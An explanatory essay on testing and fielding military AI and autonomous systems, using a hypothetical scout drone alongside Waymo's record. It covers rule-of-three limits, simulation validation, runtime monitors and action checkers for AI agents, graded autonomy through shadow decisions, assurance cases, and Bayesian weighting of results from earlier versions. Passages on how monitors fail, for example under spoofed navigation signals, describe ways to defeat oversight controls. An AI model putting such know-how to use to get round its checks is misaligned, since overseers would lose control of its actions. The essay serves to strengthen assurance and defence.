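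When testers hide ten vehicles on a range and the drone reports seven, they know it missed three. In service, soldiers can count the false alarms they investigate, but they may learn of a missed vehicle only if they later come across it. They also choose when to fly the drone. If they stop sending it into forests because it does badly there, its recorded success rate will rise even though the drone hasn't improved.

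The January strategy calls for measures of deployment speed, use and effect on missions. Use is easy to count, but people may use a tool often because it is convenient, because they were told to, or because they have stopped checking its answers. The effect on missions is closer to what a commander cares about, but it is hard to isolate. If a platoon finds more vehicles this month, the cause may be a better drone or a more careless enemy.

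Soldiers in a trial normally know that the equipment is unproven, and a safety officer can stop the exercise. A platoon in combat may not know that the latest update has never been used in the field. Soldiers have limited freedom to refuse in either case, so telling them about the uncertainty matters more than asking for formal consent. A Ukrainian unit that spends its own points on a drone has at least chosen it, but officials who field a system accept the risk on behalf of civilians near a wrongly identified vehicle, who have no choice.

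A bad test result can delay the next version. Once a system is in service, withdrawing it may leave soldiers with a gap in their equipment, and a commander may have to explain the decision. The January strategy does provide for dropping AI capabilities based on measured use and effect on missions, but neither its public text nor NSPM-11 sets an error rate at which units must stop using a system.

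Richard and colleagues suggest a way to fill this gap. They accept that some evidence about AI agents can only come from service, and conclude that the decision to field should become "a continuing act". Approval would depend on evidence that expires under defined conditions, and a named person would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For the scout drone, approval might lapse after three months, after any retraining, or when spot checks show that the drone has missed more than two vehicles in ten. An officer would then have to renew the approval or ground the drones.

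Such a rule can preserve most of the speed, since soldiers still get the drone early. It also limits *D*, how long a faulty version stays in use, if somebody carries out the checks. Without the checks, the argument for fielding first depends on soldiers noticing the faults.

### Has evaluation kept up?

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon has expanded its use of AI faster than its capacity to evaluate it. They think many non-statutory barriers were long overdue for removal, but that the department also needed more testers, facilities, training and policies than it has put in place.

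They point to the 2026 US campaign against Iran. By their account, the US military used Anthropic's Claude, through a Palantir system called Maven, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or roughly one every 86 seconds. If 5% of such a list were wrong (an invented figure), it would contain 50 bad targets, and commanders might act on some of them before anyone had assessed the first strikes. Feedback within days would be quick for a scout drone but could be too slow for a targeting system.

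In May 2026 the department increased the number of frontier AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry saw no matching increase in evaluation facilities, staff or legal capacity. Demand for testing will probably keep growing. The Pentagon plans for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

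Kane and Chaudhry also worry that operators will trust fluent answers too readily. They cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. HalluLens dates from 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to current models' error rates. The concern about trust depends less on the model, because operators tend to check a system less as it becomes more reliable.

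They also argue that rushed evaluation could slow adoption. Operators who don't know where a model fails may stop trusting it after a few unexpected failures, and then work around it. This is a good reply to officials who measure success by the number of deployments, because a model can reach every office within a month and still do little useful work.

Some of Kane and Chaudhry's criticisms go too far. They attribute the 30-day deployment mandate to NSPM-11 as well as the January strategy, and say that the presidential memorandum did not identify an office responsible for assurance, but it assigned the test methods to named officials with a deadline. They have a stronger case on funding, since the memorandum provides none and makes the test range depend on future funding. They also say that the department missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and said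 nothing about their status. The department had publicly launched one of those projects, Agent Network, in June, though a launch announcement is not a test result.

The best argument for fielding first is that waiting has risks too. If evaluators take six months to approve a new model, staff will spend those months using an older one that may make more mistakes, or doing the work by hand and making their own. A department that waits for a complete evaluation workforce may wait for years, and its evaluators will learn slowly if they have no real use to study. Thirty days is enough to run thousands of automated trials, and commanders can begin with tasks where errors do little harm and are easy to spot.

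This reply works well for drafting, translation and document search, where a person can check the output against a source. It is much weaker for targeting. Thirty days of automated trials can measure how often a model misreads a report, but not how carefully a tired officer will check its thousandth recommendation. That evidence has to come from longer exercises or from use. If it comes from use, reviewers with the authority to suspend the system have to independently examine a sample of the recommendations, including those that officers accepted without question. These reviewers are part of the capacity that Kane and Chaudhry say is missing.

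## The case for limiting what the system may do

Fielding first depends on somebody noticing a fault before it does much harm, so it is a poor plan for failures that would be unacceptable even once. If the scout drone misses a vehicle, the platoon can usually cope, and the 80% requirement allows for some misses. It would be far worse if the drone strayed into the path of a crewed helicopter, or reported an ambulance as an enemy vehicle and artillery fired on it.

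A buyer might want each of these to happen in fewer than one search in 1,000. Supporters of limits argue that no affordable amount of field testing can show that the rates are that low, whether in one large test or many small ones. They would restrict what the drone may do, test the restrictions, and relax them as evidence accumulates.

### What a clean test record can show

Suppose a serious failure occurs in a fraction *p* of searches, independently each time. The chance of *n* searches without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* clean searches, testers can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't reject satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

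*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Unless *n* is small, this is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Searches without a serious failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

After 60 searches without a serious failure, the size of the large final test in earlier examples, the system could still fail seriously in almost one search in 20. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers need 2,995 searches without a serious failure. A platoon that flies a dozen searches in a two-day tactical test would have to hold 250 such tests, or 500 days in the field. If one serious failure occurs, the number of searches needed rises to about 4,700.

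The same arithmetic applies to small tests as to large ones, and testers can pool the results of small tests only if they can justify combining different versions of the drone. Grouping trials raises the limit further, to about 13% if the 60 searches are worth only about 21 independent ones, as in the earlier example of outings of ten.

The formula accounts only for evidence from failure-free trials, but engineers often know more. If the drone's battery holds 30 minutes of charge, they don't need thousands of flights to show that it won't fly all day. Supporters of limits want the safety argument to rest more on reasons like this and less on the number of trials.

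### Driverless cars

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. About 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

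By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven about that far, 271.3 million miles, without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. This doesn't settle Kalra and Paddock's question, because their figure assumes no deaths and uses a national rate. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough in its areas for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, so it publishes no separate rate for them.

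The mileage is enough to measure more common events. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, which is 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, the reduction was 95%, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The comparison is partly estimated because people don't report every crash to the police, but the method is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

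The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and its cities get hardly any snow. It also pools all of Waymo's software releases, because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each. Even 271 million miles are therefore weak evidence about last month's release. Waymo approves each release by checking it against acceptance criteria before deployment, not by total mileage, and then uses the crash record to see whether that process is working.

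An excellent average can also hide a specific fault. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles after some had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company said it knew of no collisions or injuries connected with the closed lanes. Such a fault could seriously endanger road workers but might barely affect the injury rate, because most trips involve neither a closed lane nor a police officer directing traffic.

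### Simulation and how to validate it

Simulation can supply far more trials than a field test. For the scout drone, engineers might work through increasingly realistic stages:

1. They run the recognition model on recorded and computer-generated pictures.
2. They run all the drone's software in a simulated landscape with wind, trees and a draining battery.
3. They connect the drone's actual computer to the simulator, which can reveal whether it is too slow or overheats.
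4. They fly a real drone over a test range, but add simulated vehicles to its video.
5. Soldiers search for real vehicles.

Each stage of testing costs more per trial than the one before it but leaves out less of what the system will face in use. The first stage might involve a million pictures, and the last might involve 60 searches.

Simulation also lets engineers study events too dangerous to stage. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers around Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of one driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the chain of events, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo could gather this useful evidence without waiting for more fatal crashes. But the crashes all came from human driving, so the exercise couldn't reveal a kind of crash that only a driverless car would cause.

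Engineers have to validate a simulator against live trials. They should record its predictions before the trials, so that they can't adjust them afterwards, and compare each set of conditions separately. Suppose the simulator predicts that the drone will succeed in 90% of searches for vehicles in the open and 60% for vehicles under netting. In live trials it succeeds in 18 of 20 and 6 of 20. The first result matches the prediction. If the second prediction were right, there would be less than a 1% chance of six or fewer successes, so the simulated netting is probably wrong. The engineers correct it, then test the correction in new live trials, because the old ones are no longer an independent check.

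Validation runs into the rare-failure problem too. A serious failure in the field either also appears in the simulator or does not, so

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of real failures that the simulator misses.

Ten thousand clean simulated searches reduce the first term on the right to about 0.03%. The second term depends on live trials. If testers repeat 60 live searches in the simulator and find no failure that the simulator missed, such failures could still occur in up to 4.9% of searches, by the rule of three. The simulated searches have therefore hardly improved the overall guarantee.

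Engineers can do better if they have a physical reason to trust the simulator. They understand battery drain well enough to rely on a simulated battery over a wide range of conditions. They have much less reason to trust simulated camouflage or a simulated enemy.

One compromise is to give simulated results less weight than live ones, but testers then have to justify the weight they choose, because the limit depends on it. Suppose they have 6,000 clean simulated searches and 60 clean live ones. If they count 50 simulated searches as one live search, they have the equivalent of 180 live searches, and the limit falls from 4.9% to about 1.7%. If they count 500 as one, it falls only to about 4%.

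*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues for combining evidence in this general way, across models and tests with different degrees of realism. It also notes that the government may have no right to see a company's training and test data, which would make this harder. Testers can't judge how much weight to give a contractor's million simulated runs if they don't know what the contractor simulated.

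Many of the best simulation tools come from the car industry and other civilian fields. In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) at the German institute fortiss recommend that armed forces adapt these tools, because military software now has to change within days or hours. They also want trials under jamming and enemy interference before anyone relies on the results, and they don't expect to validate the whole process with real operators until 2029 or 2030.

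### Runtime limits

A runtime limit is a separate mechanism that stops or overrides a system when it leaves permitted behaviour. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) describe an example in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a report from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research non-profit that advises the Pentagon. The Air Force was developing software to sit between an aircraft's experimental autonomy and its controls. If the aircraft entered forbidden conditions, such as the wrong airspace, the software would take over. Until such software is ready, a person with a remote control can do the same job if the task leaves enough time for a human to react.

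To keep the scout drone inside its search area, engineers could add a small monitor with its own satellite-navigation receiver. Several times a second, the monitor works out how far the drone would travel before it could stop. If the drone flies at 15 metres per second, the monitor needs half a second to take control, and the drone can slow by 3 metres per second every second, the distance is

15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 3) = 45 metres.

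The monitor has to start turning the drone around when it is 55 metres from the boundary, regardless of the main software's commands. That distance includes 10 metres for error in the measured position.

The monitor follows a few written rules and contains no learned model, so ordinary software testing works well on it. Testers can also create the situation it exists for by ordering the drone to fly toward the boundary hundreds of times, instead of waiting for it to stray.

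This greatly reduces the number of trials needed. Suppose the drone never heads out of its area in 60 ordinary searches, so the plausible rate of heading out is at most 4.9%. Testers then send it at the boundary 299 times, and the monitor stops it every time, so the plausible rate of monitor failure is at most 1%. The drone leaves its area only if it heads out and the monitor fails, so the combined rate is at most 0.049 × 0.01, or about one in 2,000. Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90%. These 359 trials give a lower limit than 2,995 ordinary searches would.

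The result depends on the monitor working as well when the drone really strays as it did when testers made it stray on purpose. The monitor is most likely to do worse when the same cause makes both it and the main software fail. If the enemy broadcasts false satellite-navigation signals, the main software may fly the drone the wrong way while the monitor detects no problem. Giving the monitor a separate receiver doesn't help if that receiver accepts the same false signals. The monitor needs a different source of information, such as a camera that tracks the ground.

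AI agents that work with software can have similar checks. Richard and colleagues describe tools that let testers write exact rules, for example about which kinds of action need prior authorisation. A checker compares each action with the rules just before the agent carries it out, and blocks any that break them. Because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run, other designs guarantee only a stated minimum probability that it will comply.

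Such rules work best for setting boundaries. A checker can enforce "send no order to a unit without an officer's approval" because it can recognise an order and look for the approval. But nobody can state precisely what "support the commander's main effort" requires, so a checker can't enforce that. The drone's monitor has the same difficulty with ambulances. To block a false report, it would have to recognise an ambulance itself, which would require a learned model with failures of its own.

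### Permissions that widen with evidence

If no mechanism can check a decision reliably, commanders can withhold permission to act on it. Porter and colleagues propose doing this in stages for systems that are too dangerous to test fully in the field and too hard to simulate convincingly. They call the approach "Graded Autonomy with Limited Capability Fielding", and they model it on the training of hospital doctors:

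1. Developers build and train the complete system, including its riskier abilities.
2. Testers evaluate the least risky ability that would still be useful, and the service fields the system for that alone, under supervision.
3. During real operations and exercises, the system records what it would have done with its other abilities, without doing it. The report calls these "shadow" decisions.
4. Evaluators study the shadow decisions. If they are good enough, the system gets permission to use the next ability, at first only with a person approving each action.
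5. As evidence accumulates, commanders reduce the supervision or allow a riskier task.

In the report's example, an autonomous fighter aircraft starts with reconnaissance only. On those missions it records when it would have used electronic attack against enemy equipment. If evaluators approve of its choices, it may carry out such attacks, but a person has to authorise each one.

Many programmes add new abilities after fielding, but in this scheme the riskier ability already exists in nearly final form, and evidence about it accumulates while it awaits approval. The software can stay unchanged throughout. Porter and colleagues advise against systems that keep learning during operations, because each change could make the system worse and would need testing. They prefer to save new experiences for periodic retraining.

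Shadow decisions can nearly solve the problem of sample size. The 20 platoons in the earlier example flew a combined 300 searches a week. At that rate, they would record 2,995 shadow decisions within ten weeks, with little extra risk to anyone.

Evaluators need to know the right answer for each decision, however, and some decisions are easier to shadow than others. Suppose a soldier steers the drone over a town while its software runs in the background. The recognition model receives the same input it would in normal use, so evaluators can judge its reports. The route planner is harder to judge. If it would have turned left where the soldier turned right, there is no footage from the left-hand street, and the rest of the recording comes from a flight the planner would not have made. Evaluators have the same problem with an attack that the software chooses but nobody carries out, because they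 can't observe how the enemy would have responded.

Waymo also widens permissions in stages when it enters a new city. According to its announcements, a specialist first sits behind the wheel, then employees ride without a specialist, and finally the public can book rides.

Waymo also reduced what its cars were allowed to do on freeways. It launched freeway rides in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* That month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger operating area in the north of the state, shown on an official Waymo map. After 13 incidents involving construction zones in April and May 2026, Waymo kept its cars off highways until it could update the software, as Curry (2026) reported in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*.

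In November 2026 the California department barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. The Machine Record's incident registry entry *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the department said three cars had driven into restricted construction zones and a fourth had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic, and that it called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". A regulator can evidently withdraw a permission even when thousands of vehicles are in service. It helped that the state had the authority to do so and that the cars could still earn money on other roads.

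### How an assurance case joins the evidence

A programme that uses simulation, runtime limits and staged permissions will have several kinds of evidence, none sufficient alone. An assurance case sets out how this evidence fits together. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, proposes a version for military AI. The main claim in such a case is that a system will achieve its purpose without unacceptable risk while it operates within a defined scope. A separate plan explains how the programme will establish and maintain that claim, with new checks at regular intervals or after particular events.

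The defined scope matters because a narrow claim needs less evidence. Richard and colleagues concluded that public testing methods can't support broad claims about AI agents, for the reasons covered earlier, but may support four narrower kinds as the methods mature:

- The agent is fit for one stated role in stated conditions.
- Testers can recognise a bad sequence of steps, even when the final answer looks acceptable.
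- A checker blocks certain high-consequence actions before they happen.
- The agent's behaviour varies from run to run by no more than a measured amount.

An assurance case can also record the expiry conditions and named owners that they recommend. The scout drone's case might begin with the claim that version 6 can search open farmland by day and report suspected vehicles to the platoon without unacceptable risk. Suppose testers fly 60 such searches with civilian vehicles present. Three narrower claims could support the main one:

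| Claim | Evidence | Evidence expires if | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone succeeds in at least 80% of searches | 54 successes in 60, with six missed vehicles | Developers retrain the model, the season changes or the enemy adopts new camouflage | Programme manager |
| It leaves its area in fewer than 1 search in 1,000 | It never headed out in 60 searches, and the monitor stopped all 299 deliberate attempts | Engineers change the monitor or airframe, the enemy starts faking navigation signals or any drone escapes | Aviation safety officer |
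| Soldiers pass on a civilian vehicle as a military one in fewer than 1 search in 1,000 | The drone made no such error in 60 searches, and soldiers caught 57 of 60 false reports that testers planted | The platoon changes, or soldiers start missing more planted reports | Company commander |

Each row also needs an argument that the evidence applies in service. The first row needs the argument described earlier, that the test conditions resemble those in service. For the second row, testers have to explain why a single cause is unlikely to make the drone's navigation and the monitor fail together.

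The tests do not support the third claim. After 60 searches without an error, the drone's error rate could still be as high as 4.9%. Soldiers missed three of the 60 planted reports, so they could plausibly miss up to about 12%. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly one in 165, far more than one in 1,000. Even that figure assumes that soldiers catch genuine errors as easily as planted ones.

The company commander can narrow the permission so that the platoon may use the drone's reports to decide where to send a patrol, but not to request artillery fire. A false report could then send a patrol on a needless and possibly dangerous walk, rather than get an ambulance crew killed. The programme can plant more false reports, improve the display or require a second source, then ask for the wider permission again. Without the written case, officials might have looked at 54 successes, no false reports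 and a working monitor, and approved all uses at once.

The expiry conditions work only if someone can tell when they have been met. Retraining is easy to notice, but a new kind of camouflage may not be. A calendar limit gives some protection against changes nobody has noticed.

Richard and colleagues describe another check for systems that accumulate memory. Engineers keep a frozen copy of the system as approved, and periodically feed the same live inputs to the copy and to the system in service. If the outputs diverge, the test evidence may no longer apply. They say it is still an open question how much divergence should trigger a new test. They also point to medical-device regulation, where a manufacturer can agree a limited range of changes with the regulator in advance, so that small updates don't require a full new review.

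### Where limits fall short

A simulator contains only what its builders put in. If nobody thought of a police officer waving traffic through a red light, a billion simulated miles won't include one. Randomly varying the weather, lighting and traffic won't add one either, because it only recombines what is already there. Live trials can turn up surprises that no one programmed, and test pilots have rejected autonomous flying behaviour that had worked in a simulator. This is a good reason to take simulated failures more seriously than simulated successes, since a failure gives engineers something to check in the field, while a success may mean only that the simulator left something out.

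Limits can also fail, even when the system detects the danger. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be impassable, but only slowed down and drove on, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. The car would have passed a test that checked only whether it detected the water, although its response was too weak.

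Repairs can also be less effective than intended. On 17 November 2025, Waymo finished deploying software meant to stop its cars from driving past stopped school buses. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry a year later into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the reported incidents had occurred after that date. An increase in driving could account for some of them, but an effective remedy should have made them rare. An assurance case would have been wrong to count the update itself as evidence of safety, because it needed results from later encounters with school buses.

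A limit strict enough to be safe may leave a system with little use. A taxi that avoids freeways is still useful, though some trips take longer, but the drone might lose more. Suppose its monitor has a 2% chance of wrongly ordering a return in each minute of flight. Over a 30-minute search, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Soldiers would soon ask for a way to switch the monitor off, and once it was off, the assurance case would no longer describe the drone they were flying. Testers should therefore measure false alarms as carefully as missed ones.

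Narrow permissions are hardest to apply in combat. A driverless-taxi company can define where its cars may go by road type, weather and speed, and keep them at the depot when those conditions aren't met. Richard and colleagues doubt that military command can define its conditions as clearly, since an enemy is trying to change them. The platoon's drone is approved for farmland by day, but the platoon may come under fire in a forest at night, when an unproven drone may be better than none. The soldiers will probably fly it anyway if the permission exists only on paper, but if software enforces the limit, they will be left without a drone when they badly need one.

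Commanders could allow an override that records each use and warns the soldiers that the test evidence no longer applies. The soldiers could then still take a risk knowingly, and the recorded flights would become evidence for permitting the system to do more. But the override also weakens the limit, because a tired platoon may start using it routinely.

An enemy who learns the limits can also exploit them. If the drone always turns for home when it loses its navigation signal, the enemy can drive it away with a cheap jammer, and if it never crosses a certain river, the enemy can park vehicles on the far bank. Porter and colleagues recommend measuring how quickly an opponent can find such weaknesses and how quickly the developers can respond. Tests on a range can provide a first estimate if the opposing team knows the drone's rules and has a few weeks to look for ways to exploit them.

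## Do results from an earlier version count for the next one?

In the year-long schedule described earlier, soldiers fly 60 scored searches with five versions of the scout drone before the final test of version 6. Testers who regard every release as a new system would use those searches to find faults but give them no weight when they judge version 6. Testers who think most of the drone carries over from one version to the next would count the earlier results and shorten the final test.

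A new icon on the soldier's screen probably doesn't affect how well the drone recognises vehicles, but a recognition model retrained from scratch may have little in common with the old one. Most updates fall between these two cases.

### Putting a discount on old results

Statisticians can give the old results a weight, *w*, from 0 (ignore them) to 1 (count them in full). Suppose the old version succeeded in 45 of 50 searches and the new one succeeds in 6 of 10, over the same mix of conditions. The requirement is still 80%.

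The usual method is Bayesian. Testers start with a "prior", a probability distribution that describes what they believe about the success rate before the test. They combine it with the test results to get a "posterior", which describes what they should believe afterwards. A uniform prior treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and affects the estimate as if testers had seen one extra success and one extra failure. The estimate for the new version is then

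(1 + 6 + 45*w*) / (2 + 10 + 50*w*).

| Weight on old results | The 50 old searches count as | Estimated success rate | Probability that the true rate is at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 58% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 73% | 23% |
| 0.4 | 20 | 78% | 43% |
| 0.6 | 30 | 81% | 59% |
| 1 | 50 | 84% | 80% |

The estimate rises above 80% once the weight exceeds 0.52. Two testers can therefore agree about what happened in every search and still disagree about whether the drone meets the requirement. A stricter buyer who wants a 95% probability that the drone is good enough would reject it at any weight.

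The weight given to the old results matters more to that buyer when the new version does well. If it succeeds in 9 of 10 searches, the probability that it meets the requirement is 68% when testers ignore the old results and 97% when they count them in full. A weight of about three-quarters is enough to reach 95%. Pooling could save a lot of testing here, because the ten new searches would support the same conclusion as the 50 earlier ones.

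Giving earlier results too much weight makes the new test almost pointless. DOT&E's *Bayesian Methods*, a guidance note for test planners, warns against priors so strong that testers can learn virtually nothing from operational data. At full weight, the estimate stays above 80% even if the new version succeeds in only 4 of 10 searches, and a version with a true success rate of 70% would do at least that well about 99% of the time. At a weight of 0.2, the new version would need 8 successes in 10 to keep the estimate above 80%, and a version with the same 70% success rate would manage that only 38% of the time.

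Old evidence also loses value with each update. Suppose each of the five early versions flew 12 searches, and every update preserves 80% of the value of earlier results. By version 6, those 60 searches are worth about 32 new ones, enough to replace half of a 60-search final test. If each update preserves only 50%, they are worth fewer than 12, and adding more early versions would never raise the total above 12. Small tests can therefore replace much of a final test only if most updates change little that matters.

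### What could justify the weight

To decide how much earlier results count, testers can start with what the developers changed. The National Research Council's 2006 report gives the example of a system that gains night vision between two stages of development. Engineers expect the difference between day and night performance to change, but not the difference between sun and rain. Testers can keep most of the old evidence about rain, heavily discount the old evidence about darkness, and run most of their new trials at night.

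This reasoning works well for hardware with separate parts. If developers retrain the scout drone's recognition model, testers can reasonably keep the old results on battery life. But retraining the model on netted vehicles may also change how it responds to haystacks, so a small change in the training data is weak evidence of a small change in behaviour.

Testers can measure the change in behaviour by running both versions on the same cases. Suppose they replay 300 saved clips that the developers have never used for training, and the old model gets 270 right while the new one gets 273. That net gain of three could come from fixing 12 old errors and making 9 new ones, in which case testers should examine the nine clips. Nine unrelated mistakes may not matter much, but nine missed vehicles under the same kind of netting would suggest that the update has made the model worse at detecting them.

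Shared cases also make the comparison more precise, because both models are tested on the same easy and difficult clips. With 12 improvements and 9 new errors, the new model's true success rate on such footage is plausibly between 2 percentage points lower and 4 points higher than the old one's, a narrower range than ten new searches could give.

If the drone then succeeds in only 6 of 10 field searches, the recognition model is probably not the main cause of the failures. Testers should look at the route planner, the soldiers' use of the display, or differences between the footage and the ground searched. They might give nearly full weight to the old recognition results but less to the old results for complete searches.

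If an AI agent's output varies from run to run, testers also need to run the old version twice. If those two runs differ on 6% of cases, a 7% difference between the old and new versions is little evidence of a change.

A third approach is to compare the two versions' test results. If both drones were equally good, the chance that at least four of the nine failures would fall among the new version's ten searches would be about 3%, which is a good reason to discount the old data. Finding no clear difference, however, would not justify pooling the data in full. If an update cut the true success rate from 90% to 75%, the new version would still succeed in seven or more of ten searches 78% of the time. The National Academies' *Examples of Combining Information*, a chapter written for the Army's Stryker armoured vehicles, notes that checks based on small samples often miss moderate differences.

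Testers should decide how much weight to give earlier results before they see the new ones. Sieck and Kolsti (2022), in *Bayesian Methods in Test and Evaluation*, recommend that the whole test team agree to the prior in advance and document the agreement. Otherwise a programme manager who sees 6 successes in 10 could give the old data more weight to improve the result. Sieck and Kolsti also advise repeating the analysis with at least one prior that uses the earlier information and one that does not. If these analyses lead to different decisions, the new test was too small to settle the question.

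A larger test of the scout drone would largely remove the disagreement. If the new version succeeds in 54 of 60 searches, the estimate is 89% whether testers ignore the 50 old searches or count them in full. If it succeeds in 36 of 60, the estimate is 60% when the old searches are ignored and 73% when they are counted in full, and the drone falls short either way.

When more testing is impossible, testers can report the worst result that their assumptions allow. If they agree only that the weight should be between 0.4 and 1, they can report an estimated success rate of at least 78% for the drone. *Conservative Bayesian inference* applies a similar idea to software that must fail very rarely. An assessor states only the beliefs they are prepared to defend, then works out the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian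 Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the method to tests whose outcomes may be related, such as ten searches on the same foggy morning.

### Experience with the Stryker

The Acquisition Innovation Research Center, a group of universities that does research for the Pentagon, has tried to make such methods practical for DOT&E. More broadly, it aims to combine results from contractors' tests, developmental tests, live-fire tests and operational tests. Its main worked example uses public data on the reliability of the Stryker family of vehicles in developmental and operational testing.

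Freeman and Kerr (2023), in *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)*, describe three ways to combine the two sets of data:

- Analysts can fit one model to everything. The model can include assumptions about how the phases differ, for example that vehicles are less reliable in operational tests than in developmental ones. Analysts have to refit the whole model whenever new data arrive.
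- Analysts can turn the result of each phase into the prior for the next, and choose a discount if the vehicle or its surroundings have changed. The table above uses this approach.
- Analysts can treat the weight as another unknown and estimate it from how well the old and new data agree. This requires fewer judgements but much more computing.

Estimating the weight doesn't settle the argument over the scout drone, because ten searches provide little information about what the weight should be. If testers begin by treating every weight between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the average weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.37 after they see the 6 successes in 10, and the estimated success rate is about 74%. That is a sensible compromise, but it depends heavily on the initial assumption about the weight.

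Krometis, Provost and colleagues (2025) found much the same with real data. Their paper, *A Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Integrated Test and Evaluation*, compared several methods on the Stryker data and measured how each assumption affected the results. They concluded that combining the data was promising, but that analysts needed careful, justifiable assumptions to get defensible results.

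The Stryker is an easier case than a drone whose developers keep retraining its model. The analysis mainly had to relate results from two kinds of test, and engineers have long experience of how heavy vehicles wear out. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (Freeman and Kerr, 2024) recommends giving earlier results less weight when a system changes, but testers still have to decide how much less.

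A contractor who chooses which test runs to share could report 45 successes in 50 runs for a drone that failed many others. Giving those results less weight would not reliably correct for selective reporting, so testers would need a complete log that includes abandoned runs and lists the version flown in every run.

### The danger of repeated attempts

Frequent testing gives a poor system more chances to pass. If a bad drone has a 5% chance of passing each test, it has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of passing at least one of five independent tests. A drone just below the 80% requirement passes the 60-search test, with its pass mark of 54, about 3% of the time. Over five independent attempts, that rises to about 14%.

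A pass on the fifth attempt may be genuine, since the developers may have fixed the drone. But if officials look only at the last test, they can't tell whether the drone was repaired or just lucky. Suppose four versions each succeed in 48 of 60 searches, and the fifth succeeds in 54. The fifth version's success rate is 90%, while the pooled rate for all five is 82%. Testers who would have given weight to earlier successes should give the same weight to these weaker results, unless they can show what the developers repaired.

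Testers can also make each test stricter, so that the risks from all the attempts add up to an acceptable total. If the programme allows five attempts and raises the pass mark from 54 to 55, the chance that a drone just below the requirement passes at least one falls to about 6%. But a good drone, with a true rate of 90%, then passes any one attempt only 44% of the time instead of 61%. This method works only if testers count every attempt, including any that the programme later calls practice.

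A similar problem arises within a single test if testers keep checking the results and stop as soon as the results look good. Sieck and Kolsti list early stopping among the benefits of Bayesian methods, because testers can update their conclusions after every trial. Freeman and Kerr describe an analysis of how many miles of Stryker testing the Army could have saved by stopping once the answer was clear. Testers can stop early safely if they choose the stopping rule in advance and work out how often it would pass a bad system.

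A "sequential" test uses a rule designed from the start to account for repeated checks. For the scout drone, testers could keep a running ratio: the probability of the results so far if the true success rate is 90%, divided by their probability if it is 80%. The ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and each failure multiplies it by 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. The drone passes if the ratio reaches 20 and fails if it drops to 0.1 or below.

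A drone that never failed would pass after 26 searches, and one that failed its first four would fail the test. It takes about six successes to offset each failure. An 80% drone has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often testers check, and a 90% drone has at most a 10% chance of failing the test. The test takes about 55 searches on average for an 80% drone and about 70 for a 90% drone, compared with 120 for the fixed test with comparable risks in the earlier table.

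This design assumes that the drone stays the same. If the developers install an update after search 40, testers have to restart the ratio or justify how much of the earlier evidence they carry forward. A sequential test also needs soldiers and ranges to be available for an uncertain period, so the average saving may be hard to achieve with a warship or a large exercise.

### How medical regulators handle updates

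Medical regulators face the same problem with AI that reads scans or monitors patients. Manufacturers want to improve their models, but fully reviewing each version would be slow. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application for the original device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again.

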